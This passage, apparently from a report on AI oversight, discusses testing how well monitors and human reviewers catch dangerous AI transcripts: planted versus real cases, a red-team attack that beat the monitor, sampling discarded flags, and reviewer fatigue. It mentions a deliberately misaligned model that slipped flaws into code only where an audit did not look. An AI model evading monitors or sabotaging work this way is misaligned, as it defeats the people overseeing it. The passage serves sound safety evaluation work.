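Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones. The *Alignment Risk Update* reports that Anthropic's current monitor caught all of the synthetic transcripts showing dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real internal transcripts chosen for reckless behaviour or security risks. Its earlier monitor had caught 92 per cent of the synthetic transcripts and six of the seven real ones. Seven transcripts are too few to establish a difference between real and synthetic cases (the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for five of seven is 29 to 96 per cent), but testing the current monitor only on the synthetic set would not have revealed its two misses.

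An average can also hide poor performance on the hardest cases. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. The current monitor withstood about three-quarters of the medium-effort strategies, but it caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. The overall detection rate in a test like this depends on how many cases of each kind the developer includes, so the developer should publish results by kind and difficulty.

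Real incidents can make the test set more realistic. The developer could rerun transcripts like those of the four break-ins in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) through the pipeline whenever the filters change. It would have to alter the details before testing people who had already heard about the incidents.

Readers may also learn to recognise planted cases by their style. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate projected images for visual flaws. They warn that flaws and implausible scenarios could make threat image projection less effective. A developer can check for this by mixing planted cases with real alerts and asking experienced readers to pick out the planted ones. If they do better than chance, the detection rate for planted cases probably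 overstates how often they would catch a real one.

Even if planted cases look exactly like real ones, a reader who finds something alarming has good reason to think it is probably a test. If a team plants 100 cases a year and sees two real ones, about 98 per cent of the serious cases in its queue are tests. Everyone therefore has to treat a case as real until the person with the list of planted cases tells them otherwise.

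The extra workload is a weaker objection. Anthropic's researchers were still reviewing about 50 transcripts a week in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If two planted cases reached them each week, they would have 4 per cent more to read and would see about 100 planted cases a year. More than two a week would have to be planted, because the monitor and filter would not pass all of them on. Building realistic cases probably takes much more effort than reading them.

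Planted cases cannot represent a danger that nobody has imagined. In Anthropic's most recent exercise with a deliberately misaligned model, an alignment audit failed to detect a model that introduced flaws into code, because it did so only in circumstances the audit did not reproduce. The company's monitoring did detect it. A developer can get some idea of how its readers handle surprises by reserving certain kinds of case for measurement and never using them in training. But somebody still had to think of those kinds, so the developer also needs to look at real material that the review process has discarded.

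### Checking what the process discarded

A random sample of discarded items can limit how many real cases the process may have missed. Suppose the discarded items contain $M$ real cases, a second team rereads a random fraction $f$ of the items, and it recognises a share $r$ of the real cases it sees. The chance that it finds none is about $(1-fr)^M$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on the number missed:

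$$M = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-fr)} \approx \frac{3}{fr}.$$

This applies the rule of three to the number of cases instead of their prevalence. In an earlier example, a filter dismissed 9,500 flags a week. If a second team rereads 300 of a week's dismissed flags and finds no real cases, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the filter discarded no more than about 93 real cases that week, provided the team would recognise any real case it read. If the team recognises only 70 per cent of real cases, the limit rises to about 134.

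One week's check is therefore a weak guarantee, but repeated checks give a stronger one. The limit depends on the fraction of items reread, not the number of items, so if the team rereads the same fraction every week for a year and finds nothing, the limit of 134 applies to the whole year. That is an average of fewer than three missed cases a week.

If the team finds one real case among the 300, the simple estimate is that the filter discarded about 32 real cases that week, but the interval is very wide, from 1 to about 175. Finding out why the filter discarded that case, and searching for others like it, would be more useful than refining the estimate.

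Random checks use real traffic, so they avoid the problems of artificial test cases and can reveal unfamiliar dangers, but they often miss very rare cases. If five real cases are hidden among the 9,500 flags, a sample of 300 has a 15 per cent chance of including at least one. The second team may also miss the same kinds of case as the first. Planting a few known cases in its sample gives an estimate of $r$, but only for the kinds of danger that the developer knows how to imitate.

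The developer should draw separate samples from what the monitor never flagged, what the filter discarded and what readers dismissed. Finding no real cases in the sample of dismissed items is no evidence about the much larger number of items the readers never saw.

### Session limits, rotation and breaks

Employers often respond to tired reviewers by limiting their sessions, rotating them between tasks or giving them more breaks. These measures can make the work more bearable, which is reason enough to offer them. However, a fatigue questionnaire cannot show whether they help reviewers catch more real cases.

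The English breast-screening study and the European airport study described earlier did measure detection, and their results favor letting readers control their pace over imposing a fixed time limit. The evidence for breaks is weaker, because the extra recalls after a break in the English study may reflect a lower threshold for recall rather than better detection of cancer.

Rotating auditors between explanations and other tasks has even less support, because no study appears to have measured whether it changes how many real cases they catch. Rotation could relieve monotony, but it could also interrupt the practice that helps auditors recognise ordinary explanations.

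A team could eventually use planted cases to work out how long its review sessions should be, and Becker and colleagues suggest using them to notice when someone needs a break. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of planted cases caught from 80 to 70 per cent between the first and last hour of a shift, a team would need about 290 planted cases in each of those hours. At two a week, that would take more than five years. Several developers could get an answer sooner by pooling their results. Until then, a team can let auditors stop when they feel their attention slipping, and avoid quotas that penalise them for stopping.
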